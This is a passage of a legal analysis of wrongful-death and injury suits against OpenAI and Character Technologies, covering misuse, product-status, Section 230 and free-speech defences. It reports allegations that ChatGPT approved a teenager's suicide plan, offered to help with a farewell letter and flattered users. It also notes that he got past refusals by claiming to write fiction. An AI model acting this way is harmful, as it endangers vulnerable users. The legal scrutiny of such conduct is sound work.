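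If that account is accurate, OpenAI has a serious defence. A librarian who gives a book on poisons to a reader who says he is writing a novel is not usually responsible if he was lying, and her defence is stronger if she had urged him many times to see a doctor. The Raines would say that the comparison fails because no librarian exchanges 650 messages a day with a reader who has told her about his plans.

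*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* sets out the legal defences in the answer:

- Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm.
- Adam failed to heed warnings, get help or take reasonable care.
- Other people failed "to respond to his obvious signs of distress".
- The terms of use limit OpenAI's liability.
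- Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that has largely protected online platforms from liability for what their users post, bars the claims.

OpenAI also maintains that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, which the Raines deny.

OpenAI introduces the misuse defence with the words "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", and adds that the misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part". The hedging has a practical purpose, because these defences can benefit OpenAI even if it loses the case. The California Supreme Court held in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978) that a jury can reduce an award for the injured person's own fault even under strict liability. If a jury put 30% of the responsibility on Adam, his parents would receive 30% less.

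### What rests on unseen chat logs

The public has not seen the full chat logs. Four of OpenAI's factual claims depend on them: the 100 directions to seek help, the earlier suicidal thoughts, the ignored cries for help, and the evasion of safeguards. The claim about testing depends on OpenAI's internal records, but the terms of use are public.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats without the necessary context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. The criticism is partly fair, because a complaint is advocacy, but OpenAI also selected the extracts in its own public filing. In an update on 17 December 2025, OpenAI wrote that the Raines wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make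 public.

In *Garcia*, the developer wanted more secrecy. Garcia testified that she had not been allowed to read what her son wrote in his last minutes, because Character Technologies claimed the messages as trade secrets. Her lawyers had read them and called one message the most significant evidence so far of a link between the app and his death. The public copy of their brief omits the text of that message.

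The Raines' lawyers shared Adam's account data with The Washington Post, which counted 74 warnings against suicide and 243 mentions of one particular method, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's figure of 100 may be higher because it also includes suggestions to talk to a trusted person. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people* cites the lawsuit's count of 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's replies, six times as many as Adam made.

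None of these totals shows much about causation. One message can contain both a crisis number and a dangerous answer, and a hundred early referrals would not offset a late reply that approved of a suicide plan. OpenAI's August 2025 post on fading safeguards gave a similar example, in which a chatbot correctly refers a user to a hotline but many messages later gives an answer that breaches the safeguards. A jury would need to read the messages in sequence to find out whether this happened to Adam.

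Adam's messages show what he told ChatGPT about his earlier illness, but medical records and witnesses would be better evidence of the illness itself. His parents can also argue that, if he described years of suicidal thoughts in the chats, ChatGPT generated its later replies when the transcript already showed he was vulnerable. Whether that history, or his own final act, breaks the causal link to OpenAI is a separate legal question.

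### Misuse, the terms of use and the families' replies

OpenAI relies on three rules in its terms of use. Users under 18 need the consent of a parent or guardian, and nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes the third rule, which says users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations we put on our Services". OpenAI also cites a clause saying that people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk", and a help page that tells them to check its output independently.

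The warning about checking output has little to do with the Raines' complaint. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam usable information and encouraged him, not that he died because he believed a false statement and failed to look it up.

The rules on self-harm and safeguards are more relevant. Misuse can defeat a product claim in California, but only if the defendant proves that the misuse was too unusual to be reasonably foreseeable. OpenAI would find that difficult. Its October 2025 estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning suggests that such use is not unusual, although the estimate came six months after Adam's death and does not prove what OpenAI expected beforehand. But OpenAI presumably expected some users to try to get round its safeguards, since its rules forbid it.

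The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, rejects OpenAI's claim that Adam misused ChatGPT. He called it amazing that OpenAI would accuse Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". He also argues that OpenAI twice changed the Model Spec in ways that required ChatGPT to take part in discussions of self-harm.

OpenAI can answer that talking about suicidal feelings is different from asking for help to act on them, and that it encouraged only the first. The distinction is sensible and gives the company a real argument about Adam's questions on methods. It helps much less with replies that, the Raines allege, approved of his plan or offered to help with a farewell letter, because he did not need to trick the system into giving those.

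Both sides largely agree that Adam got past some refusals by giving false reasons, such as that he was creating a character. OpenAI treats this as his fault, and the Raines treat it as a defect. A pool gate latch that a toddler can lift is a bad latch, even with a warning sign on the gate. OpenAI's best response is that a stricter system would also refuse people who really are writing fiction. That response shifts the argument from Adam's conduct to *Barker*'s risk-benefit test.

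The terms of use offer weak contractual protection against the Raines. Adam was 16, and section 6710 of the California Family Code lets minors, or their heirs if they die, cancel most contracts. A breach of the terms could still count as evidence that he was partly at fault. Adults such as Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking had no such right, but a disclaimer may not defeat their families' strict liability claims either. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court held a car dealer strictly liable for injuries even though its contract with the buyer had limited its liability.

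A developer can also use its terms to keep a dispute out of court. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the mother of another Character.AI user said the company had told her family to accept private arbitration or spend years in appeals. She said that the family began arbitration to void the contract and that the company then refused to take part.

### The Florida State University motions

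OpenAI's most recent arguments come from lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued in federal court in May 2026. Her family alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, and that it helped him plan the attack and encouraged his delusions (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). Ikner has pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges.

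OpenAI first responded in a statement to the press, saying that ChatGPT had given "factual responses" that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful. In a September 2026 motion, it argued that there were things it could not have known and that it had no duty to warn. In October, it asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that the law does not make it liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026). After the plaintiffs amended their complaints, OpenAI moved to dismiss again on 25 November, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). No ruling was publicly known by early December. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes Chabba's widow opposing OpenAI's free speech defence.

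OpenAI now takes a firmer position on product status than it did in the California cases, where it used the phrase "software-based service". It is also asking a federal judge in northern Florida to disagree with Judge Conway, who sits in another district in the state.

The public-information defence applies only partly to the suicide cases. It fits answers to questions about a method, which a search engine might also have given, but not replies that praised someone's plan or discouraged him from telling his family, because those are not facts from a public source. The Chabba family makes much the same objection, alleging that ChatGPT "accepted Ikner's framing, elaborated on it", and asked follow-up questions to keep him engaged.

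OpenAI's claim that it could not have known is also stronger in the Florida case than in *Raine*. Chabba's widow does not allege that Ikner stated his plan outright. Her complaint, quoted in *LAWSUIT* (2026), says that his conversations taken together would have led "any thinking human" to see an imminent threat, and that ChatGPT either failed to make the connection or was never designed to. She treats this failure to recognise the danger as the defect. In *Raine*, it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have recognised the danger to Adam Raine, because it also says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

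### Which defences accept that the company is in control

Each defence sends responsibility somewhere other than the company, but only some of them deny that the company controls the system.

| Defence | Where it places responsibility | Does it accept the company's control? |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards worked and the model passed its tests | The user, who ignored or defeated them | Yes |
| Misuse and breach of the terms | The user | Yes, since the company sets the rules and safeguards |
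| Earlier illness; other people's failure to help | The user's history and the people around him | It leaves the question open |
| A service, not a product | Nobody, under strict liability | Yes |
| Factual information from public sources | The person who acted on it | It leaves the question open |
| Section 230 | Whoever else supplied the content | No, as to the content |
| The company could not have known | Nobody, or the user alone | No, as to the particular conversation |

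OpenAI cites the 100 referrals in its defence as the work of its safeguards, so it cannot easily disown the harmful replies that the same model generated for the same user. It can still consistently argue that it built good safeguards and Adam got round them, but the jury would then have to decide how good those safeguards were.

Calling ChatGPT a service has a similar drawback for OpenAI. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own systems and can change or withdraw a model for everyone at once, as it did with GPT-4o, whereas a carmaker gives up control of a car when it sells it. A court that accepted the label might dismiss the strict liability claims, but the families would have a good argument in negligence that OpenAI could have stepped in at any time. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the label would be "dispositive", which seems too strong given the negligence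 argument.

OpenAI also sets the policy for what happens when it detects danger. In August 2025 it said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy (Los Angeles Times, 2025). In April 2026 it said that human reviewers check accounts flagged for possible threats to others and consider whether to notify the authorities. There are respectable reasons for treating the two kinds of case differently.

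Of the developers' defenses, Section 230 requires the strongest denial that a chatbot's words are the developer's own. The statute protects a service from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so OpenAI needs to show that ChatGPT's replies count as another person's content under the statute. That is harder to argue for a sentence that OpenAI's own model composed than for a user's post on a social network.

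OpenAI has pleaded that it could not foresee how Adam or Ikner would use ChatGPT. It could also argue that nobody can foresee what the model will write. National Law Review attributes a form of this second argument to commentary from AI developers, who suggest that ordinary design-defect analysis may not work when no one can trace an output to specific programming. Public accounts of the filings do not show OpenAI making that argument in court. In California, it might be barred by section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which prohibits defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The same section expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so it would not bar most of OpenAI's answer in *Raine*.

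## Whether a claim is about the product's design or the words it produced

American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, so strict liability does not normally apply to them. This is a problem for the families, because their most powerful evidence is what a chatbot wrote. A strict liability claim fails if the court decides that the family is really suing over the words, however terrible they were, but it can succeed if the court decides that a design fault led to the death. Attribution under strict liability therefore depends on how the court describes the claim, even when nobody disputes what the chatbot wrote.

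A family that loses on this point can still sue for negligence. But judges have made a similar distinction in negligence cases about social media, for different reasons, and a Los Angeles jury had to apply it in 2026.

### Books, games and apps

The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became seriously ill after relying on a reference book to decide which wild mushrooms they could eat. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the publisher. It distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. Strict liability applies to products, so the readers had no strict liability claim over the book's advice. Their negligence claim failed too, because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

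Other courts took the same approach to entertainment, in decisions Judge Conway cites in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the families of students shot dead at a Kentucky school blamed the video games, films and websites the gunman had used. The appeals court held that the ideas in them were not products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that a fighting game had inspired a player to stab her son, and she lost for the same reason. The facts of *Watters v. TSR* (1990) are closer to those of the chatbot cases, because the plaintiff blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide. That court would not extend strict liability to "words or pictures".

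There is an exception for information that people use like a tool. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), a California appeals court applied strict liability to a mass-produced air navigation chart that left out the highest ground near an airport. A family might use this exception if a chatbot gave someone dangerous technical information. The exception fits poorly when a chatbot praised a suicide plan, because the chart was defective for being inaccurate and the families mostly do not allege that the chatbots' statements were false.

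Apps are harder to classify than books because they have functions as well as content. Judge Conway relied on two Florida cases about them. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the company's app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app and not from any idea it expressed. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), the plaintiff objected to the dating app's design choices, such as omitting age detection and showing the nearest users first, and did not try to hold Grindr liable for users' messages. Neither case is strong authority, since *Brookes* is one state trial court's decision and the *Grindr* opinion was only a recommendation, which no judge had adopted when the parties ended the case.

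Judge Conway also cited a federal ruling on social media, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order granting and denying in part* (2023). In it, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers criticised both sides for arguing over whether whole platforms were products, and instead examined each alleged defect by its function. In the part of the order on free speech, she asked whether the company could fix the defect without changing what it communicated. It could add age checks, parental controls and time limits without changing its communication, and those claims survived. She dismissed the claim about the timing of the company's own notifications, because changing the timing would change when and how much the company published.

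A California state court (2023) had reached the opposite conclusion a month earlier. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who manages the state's coordinated social media cases in Los Angeles, held that the platforms were not products. She reasoned that product liability developed to help buyers who had no direct dealings with the manufacturer, whereas a social media company deals with every user directly and tailors what each one sees. The two tests for a design defect also assume a static thing with a known purpose. People agree on what a lawnmower is for, but a grandmother may visit a site to see pictures of her grandchildren and a business may visit it to find customers. Judge Kuhl thought the plaintiffs were complaining about a "course of conduct" that the companies carried out through their algorithms, and that negligence suited that complaint better.

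Her ruling does not bind the San Francisco judge in the ChatGPT cases, but OpenAI has good reason to cite it. ChatGPT has even more uses than Instagram, and it composes a different reply for each user. Her point about varied expectations is less persuasive here, because people who want different things from a chatbot can still agree that it should not approve of a suicide plan. The ruling is also useful to the families, since Judge Kuhl described what an algorithm does to a user as the company's own conduct without needing to call the algorithm a product.

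### How Judge Conway decided that Character.AI could be a product

Florida's rule on strict liability comes from a legal treatise that gives examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. Judge Conway therefore looked at how other courts had treated intangible things. She began with the general rule that words and ideas are not products and noted that courts disagree about online platforms. She then adopted the idea, from *Brookes* and *Grindr*, that an app can be a product when the complaint is about the app itself.

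Judge Conway then found both kinds of allegation in Garcia's complaint. Garcia objected to the sexual nature of some of Sewell's conversations and to characters' remarks about suicide, which the judge treated as content. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting tools, gave its characters human mannerisms, and did not let users exclude indecent content. The judge treated these as design choices.

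Since the interactions may have ultimately harmed Sewell, the judge still had to connect them to the design. She did so in one sentence, writing that the harmful interactions were "only possible" because of the alleged defects. She therefore concluded that Character.AI is a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it.

The words "so far as" limit the holding considerably. Garcia could not have won on strict liability by proving only that a character said something terrible to her son. The sexual exchanges remained in the case, though, as support for a separate negligence per se claim, which Judge Conway also let proceed. She did not say whether jurors deciding the product claim could treat the messages as evidence of what the defects had caused, and no court will decide that question in *Garcia* because the case settled.

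Her distinction between design and words is also less clear than it looks. She classed human mannerisms as design, but some of them are words. "Uhm" is part of a character's output, just as a remark about suicide is. In the part of the order on Google, she treated the language model's human-like nature as the alleged defect, on the theory that it led Sewell to read too much meaning into the text. That claim is about how the model writes, which is hard to describe without referring to what it writes.

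### Whether "only possible" is true

The linking sentence is most plausible for the missing age check, since a check that kept 14-year-olds off the app would have prevented all of Sewell's conversations. It is less plausible for the other alleged defects. A reporting tool helps only if somebody uses it, and Sewell, who wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with a character, had little reason to. A setting that excluded indecent content might have removed the sexual exchanges, if someone had turned it on, but left the remarks about suicide. Without the typing dots and hesitation sounds, a character could have made the same remarks, though Sewell might have found them less convincing. The missing age check gave Garcia the plausible link she needed at the pleading stage, but at trial she would have needed evidence about each defect she relied on.

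As a general rule, the sentence would cover too many cases. The bad advice in *Winter* could reach readers only because the publisher printed the book, yet the publisher won. A better rule would require the feature to be faulty as well as a cause of the harm, which would exclude printing a book but might cover letting children into an adult product.

Even this version does not satisfy critics. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls the line between defects and expression "illusory", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point, even about age checks. Nobody would call a weather app defective for lacking one, so the case for a check depends on what children would otherwise read. He also argues that the First Amendment forbids courts to require age checks online,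 but this is too broad, since the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in June 2025 that requires them on pornographic websites.

The objection is more serious for chatbots than for social media. A video app's videos would be the same if the user had to click for each one instead of scrolling through a feed. But a chatbot composes text, so if its developer trains it to agree with people, the agreement appears only in its sentences.

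This makes it easy to reword a complaint about content as one about design. "ChatGPT approved of his plan" becomes "OpenAI trained ChatGPT to approve of users' plans". Because everything a language model writes comes from its training, any complaint about its words can be reworded this way, and the rule that words are not products would then protect no chatbot developer. In *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, Calvert (2026) quotes the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky's related point about addictive design, which is that novels and television series use cliffhangers to keep people reading or watching, and nobody thinks that makes them defective.

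One of a family's two answers is that an injury can have more than one cause. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al* (2025), Meta argued that endless scrolling had merely led a user to other people's posts. Judge Kuhl replied that a feature can be a cause of harm even if it works by keeping someone in front of harmful content. This answer works well for features such as memory or the lack of a time limit, which a developer can change separately from the text, but not for sycophancy, where the feature and the text are the same thing.

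The families need a different answer for sycophancy, and they may find one in *Hardin v. PDX* (2014). A woman lost her sight after taking a drug whose printed leaflet lacked the manufacturer's most serious warning. A software company had modified its program so that pharmacies could print a shorter leaflet. The company argued that information is not a product, but the California appeals court answered that she was blaming the program, not the information it produced. The court let her claim continue without deciding whether the theory was right. A family could similarly argue that if GPT-4o approves of suicide plans in a measurable share of test conversations, the fault lies in the program, and the reply to one teenager is evidence of that fault.

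Judge Kuhl thought *Hardin* concerned a simple feature that treated everyone alike, which ChatGPT is not. Another difficulty with the answer is that an expert who counts harmful replies must first decide which replies are harmful, and that is a judgement about content. The *Hardin* argument does establish that a design claim asserts more than a content claim does, namely a tendency that the developer could have measured and reduced. But a jury could not decide a design claim without reading what the chatbot wrote.

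### Which allegations survive a strict separation

A court might still insist on separating the design from the words. The most workable test is whether the company could fix the defect without changing what it communicates. Judge Gonzalez Rogers used this test for free speech, and did not write it for chatbots or as a definition of a product. The table applies it to the main allegations against Character Technologies and OpenAI.

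| Alleged fault | Would fixing it change what the chatbot writes? | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|
| No effective age check | No | Yes |
| No reporting tools or notices to parents | No | Yes |
| No adequate warning to users or parents | No, if the warning appears outside the chat | Yes, as failure to warn |
| Typing dots | No | Probably |
| No setting to exclude indecent content | Only for users who choose it | Probably |
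| Memory on by default | Indirectly, by changing what the model can draw on | Probably |
| Safeguards that fade in long chats | No, if the fix is a time limit; yes, if it is better training | Only with a time limit as the safer design |
| No automatic stop when a user discloses a suicide plan | It prevents replies because of their subject | Doubtful |
| Hesitation sounds and the word "I" | Yes | No |
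| Sycophancy and invitations to keep talking | Yes | No |
| Sexual exchanges and remarks about suicide | Yes | No |

The surviving claims fit cases about children better than cases about adults. Age checks and notices to parents would not have helped Zane Shamblin or Joseph Ceccanti, who were both adults. Their families would have to rely on claims about memory settings, time limits and warnings, none of which addresses what the chatbot told the two men. The Raines would keep their claim about letting a 16-year-old use ChatGPT but lose the one about its offer to help with a farewell letter.

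Failure to warn may be the most valuable of the surviving claims. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers, and Judge Conway found that sufficient. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let similar claims proceed because social media companies could give warnings without altering anything they published. Each family would need to prove that the parents would have seen a warning and acted on it.

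Judge Conway did not require such a strict separation between design and words. Her order lets a plaintiff trace the effects of a design choice into the conversation. Developers would benefit from a court that declined to consider the conversation, since it contains most of the damaging evidence.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The design theory has now won before a jury, though in a case about social media. A 20-year-old woman, called K.G.M. in court papers, alleged that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million, and Google, which owns YouTube, was liable for the other $1.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Asks Court to Toss Verdict in Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026).

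On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jurors found that Meta was negligent "in the design or operation of Instagram", that it failed to give adequate warning, and that each failing was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They did not decide a strict liability claim, because Judge Kuhl had ruled in 2023 that the platforms are not products. Commentators still often describe this as a product liability verdict. Calvert, for example, writes that K.G.M.'s lawyers treated the platforms as defectively designed goods, which is a fair description of the lawyers' approach but not of the claims the jury decided.

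Judge Kuhl told the jurors that they could consider only the features and activities that made up a platform's design or operation, such as endless scrolling on Instagram and autoplay on YouTube. They could not hold a company liable for allowing other people's content on its platform or for recommending that content to K.G.M. These instructions reflected Section 230.

The companies argued that the content was the real cause, and that K.G.M. kept watching because of what she was watching and not because of the "scroll mechanism" (Nunez, Harper and German, 2026, *Landmark $6 Million Verdict Holds Social Media Platforms Liable for Harm*). She testified that she preferred Instagram to Facebook because she liked the content. But she also testified that the scrolling and automatic play had harmed her, and an expert testified that such features can cause this kind of harm. Judge Kuhl left the jury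 to decide between the two explanations.

On 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features harmed K.G.M. regardless of any content on it. She noted that the jurors had been told repeatedly not to consider content, and she held that Section 230 does not cover the companies' own design choices. She also rejected the First Amendment defence, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Meta said it expected an appeal court to reverse her decision, and Google said it would appeal.

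*K.G.M.* is an imperfect guide to the chatbot suits because other people write the posts on Instagram, whereas OpenAI's system writes ChatGPT's replies. Jurors in *K.G.M.* could set the posts aside and still have evidence about the feed, the hours the plaintiff spent on it and its effect on her. If jurors in *Raine* had to set ChatGPT's replies aside, they would know that Adam exchanged hundreds of messages a day and that nothing interrupted him, but not that one reply offered to help him write to his parents.

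The same difference also helps the families, because the reason for the instruction largely disappears when no third party wrote the text. American University's *What does the Meta and YouTube ruling mean* (2026) suggests that the theory could therefore "land even harder" on chatbots. That is a reasonable view of Section 230, but the rule that words are not products has never required a third-party author, and the company that won *Wilson* had made its own game.

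K.G.M. also alleged a different injury, compulsive use, which can do harm whatever is on the screen. The verdict is therefore most useful to families who allege that a chatbot made someone dependent and isolated, and less useful to those who allege that particular replies encouraged a suicide. California families suing over particular replies may do better to claim negligence, as K.G.M. did, than to argue that ChatGPT is a product. Unless the First Amendment prevents it, a jury could then read the replies and decide whether a careful company would have operated a system that produced them.

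## Whether chatbot output is protected speech, and whose speech it is

The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech. The US Supreme Court has applied it to private lawsuits since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, because a court that orders a company to pay damages is part of the government. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article by the free speech group FIRE, starts from that case and mentions a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. A First Amendment defence is valuable to developers because it could defeat a negligence claim as well as a product claim.

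Whether chatbot replies are speech also affects attribution, because if they are, a court will naturally ask who was speaking. That question is awkward for both sides.

### Earlier suits over songs, games and television

Character Technologies argued that *Garcia* resembled earlier suits that blamed suicides on Dungeons & Dragons and on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer wrote, according to Courthouse News.

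The Osbourne case, *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), is the closest precedent. John McCollum, a 19-year-old with a drinking problem and serious emotional difficulties, killed himself after an evening of listening to Osbourne's records. His parents sued Osbourne and the record company. The trial court dismissed the suit before either side presented evidence, and a California appeals court upheld the dismissal. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protected the songs and that the defendants owed McCollum no duty because they could not reasonably have foreseen his death.

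Other judges have worried about how liability would affect the music and television available to everyone else. FIRE's (2025) brief in *Garcia* cites *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), in which a Florida federal judge dismissed a suit by a boy who said that television violence had led him to kill. The brief also quotes a Texas judge who feared, in a 1997 suit over a rap album, that record companies would end up selling "only the most bland, least controversial music".

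*McCollum* binds the San Francisco judge in the ChatGPT cases, but its reasoning leaves the families some room to argue that their cases are different. The court stressed that Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier and was not interacting with any particular listener. It distinguished *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) on that basis. In *Weirum*, the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose live contest had sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey. The teenagers forced another driver off the road and killed him. ChatGPT is more like the live contest than the recorded songs in this respect, because it composes each reply for one user, sometimes minutes after he has described a plan to die.

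Character Technologies also relied on the rights of its audience. Bomboy (2025), in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, quotes the company's argument that listeners may receive speech "regardless of its source". The Supreme Court protected an audience in this way in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The decision rested on the Americans' right to read the material, so the foreign senders' own rights did not matter.

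### Incitement and instructions for crime

Two exceptions to First Amendment protection might help the families, but both depend on what somebody intended.

One is incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy only if the speaker directs it at producing imminent lawless action and it is likely to produce that action. The *McCollum* court adapted this test to suicide, asking whether Osbourne had meant his music to bring about a listener's immediate suicide and whether it was likely to. A chatbot's reply on the last night of a user's life comes much closer to meeting the imminence requirement than a song on an album does. But the test also requires that someone intended the death, and the families do not allege that OpenAI or Character Technologies wanted their users to die.

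The other exception covers detailed help with a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the victims' families sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract murder whose instructions a hired killer had followed. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book, and it later settled. No chatbot developer is known to have conceded anything similar. *Rice* might still help plaintiffs where a chatbot explained a method, since helping someone commit suicide is a crime in California, but it is a poor fit for cases where a chatbot only praised a plan.

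If chatbot output counts as speech, the families may need to prove a purpose that they can hardly attribute to anyone, so they would much prefer a court to hold that the output isn't speech.

### How Judge Conway approached the question

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida began the First Amendment analysis with who could raise the defence. People usually cannot assert someone else's rights in court, but judges make exceptions for sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge a law on behalf of the young men the law barred from buying beer. Judge Conway thought Character Technologies was similar to the vendor because Garcia wanted to restrict what the company distributed to its users. The company could therefore assert those users' right to listen.

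She added in a footnote that the chatbot itself is not a "person" and has no rights under the Bill of Rights. She cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), in which an appeals court declined to hear a free speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat. Garcia's lawyers had cited *Miles* to argue that speech needs a human speaker. The company reasonably replied that a humorous footnote about a cat did not address listeners' rights. Goldman and FIRE both complain that nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot.

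The users' right to listen would help the company only if the chatbot's output was speech. The company's lawyers compared Character.AI to social media and to video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Judge Conway found the comparisons undeveloped. She thought the company had to explain how its chatbot resembled those media, since the Supreme Court had protected games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot.

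Garcia argued that output is speech only if someone intended to convey a particular message. Judge Conway agreed with the company that this test is meant for conduct such as flag-burning, where a court must decide whether an act resembles speech. But she reasoned that ordinary speech must be expressive too, so she still had to decide whether Character.AI's output was expressive.

For that she turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. Barrett compared two ways of removing posts. If a company decides to exclude a viewpoint and writes an algorithm to find posts that express it, the algorithm carries out a human choice, which the First Amendment protects. But the owners might instead "hand the reins" to an AI tool and ask it to remove whatever is hateful, leaving a language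 model to work out what that means. Barrett asked, but did not answer, whether a human being would then have made an expressive choice.

Judge Conway wrote that Character.AI's output seemed more like the second example "at this stage of the litigation". She concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

The titles of Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) and AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* overstate the judge's order as a ruling that chatbot output is unprotected, although both texts include her qualification. The company could raise the defence again once there was evidence. A lawyer can cite the order to show that the question is too unsettled for a court to dismiss a case on that ground at the outset, but not to show that developers have lost the argument.

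### The objections, and the attempt to appeal early

Goldman objects most bluntly to Judge Conway's statement that the defendants failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" (LLM stands for large language model). Goldman replies that stringing words together is what speech means. In his view, a court can ask who the speaker is, but not whether there is speech.

FIRE makes the same point and adds that the judge gave too much weight to Barrett, who wrote only for herself and said only that the answer "might" be different for AI. It also cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, an April 2025 ruling on the game platform Roblox, in which an Illinois federal judge applied the First Amendment because people had developed the algorithms, which "generated words and images its human creators intended". That ruling helps a chatbot developer less than FIRE suggests, because nobody at Character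 Technologies intended the particular sentences that Sewell Setzer read.

The most damaging objection to the ruling is that its two halves don't fit together. Calvert's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (AEI, 2025) points out that Judge Conway had just accepted that the case was about users' right to receive speech, yet she decided it using a concurrence about companies' editorial choices. If the reader's right doesn't depend on the writer's, it is odd to ask whether a human made an expressive choice. Garcia answered that listeners' rights derive from a human speaker. The precedents don't settle this. People wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*, so the Supreme Court had no reason to consider text without a human author.

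Free speech groups also worry about what governments could do if chatbot output were not speech. FIRE asks whether officials could forbid AI systems to criticise them, or to mention the Tuskegee Airmen to a student researching the integration of the US military. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) raises the possibility of a law against chatbots writing vows for same-sex weddings. These serious concerns are reasons not to hold that chatbot output is never speech, but Judge Conway didn't hold that.

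The groups filed their proposed briefs on 23 June 2025 to support Character Technologies' request for an immediate appeal. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a judge can allow such an appeal if it concerns a controlling, debatable point of law and might significantly speed up the case. Garcia's side answered that the speech question might be important or controversial but would do little to advance the litigation, according to Mealey's *Family* (2025).

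Judge Conway turned down four requests to file outside briefs on whether to allow an immediate appeal, calling such briefs unhelpful (Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025)). She refused the appeal because the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, and because that court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations as well as a point of law (MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025)). FIRE had predicted that a ruling for the company might end the suit.

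A higher court may first reach the question through a challenge to legislation. California's Senate Bill 1119, known as "Adam's Law", restricts what companion chatbots can tell users their operators suspect are minors. It covers not only encouragement of suicide but also "excessive praise or flattery". Its main requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* makes the same argument against the law that the group made in *Garcia*. If a developer sued to block the law, the losing side could immediately appeal a ruling on a preliminary injunction, whereas the suicide cases may take years to produce a judgment.

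### The case for waiting

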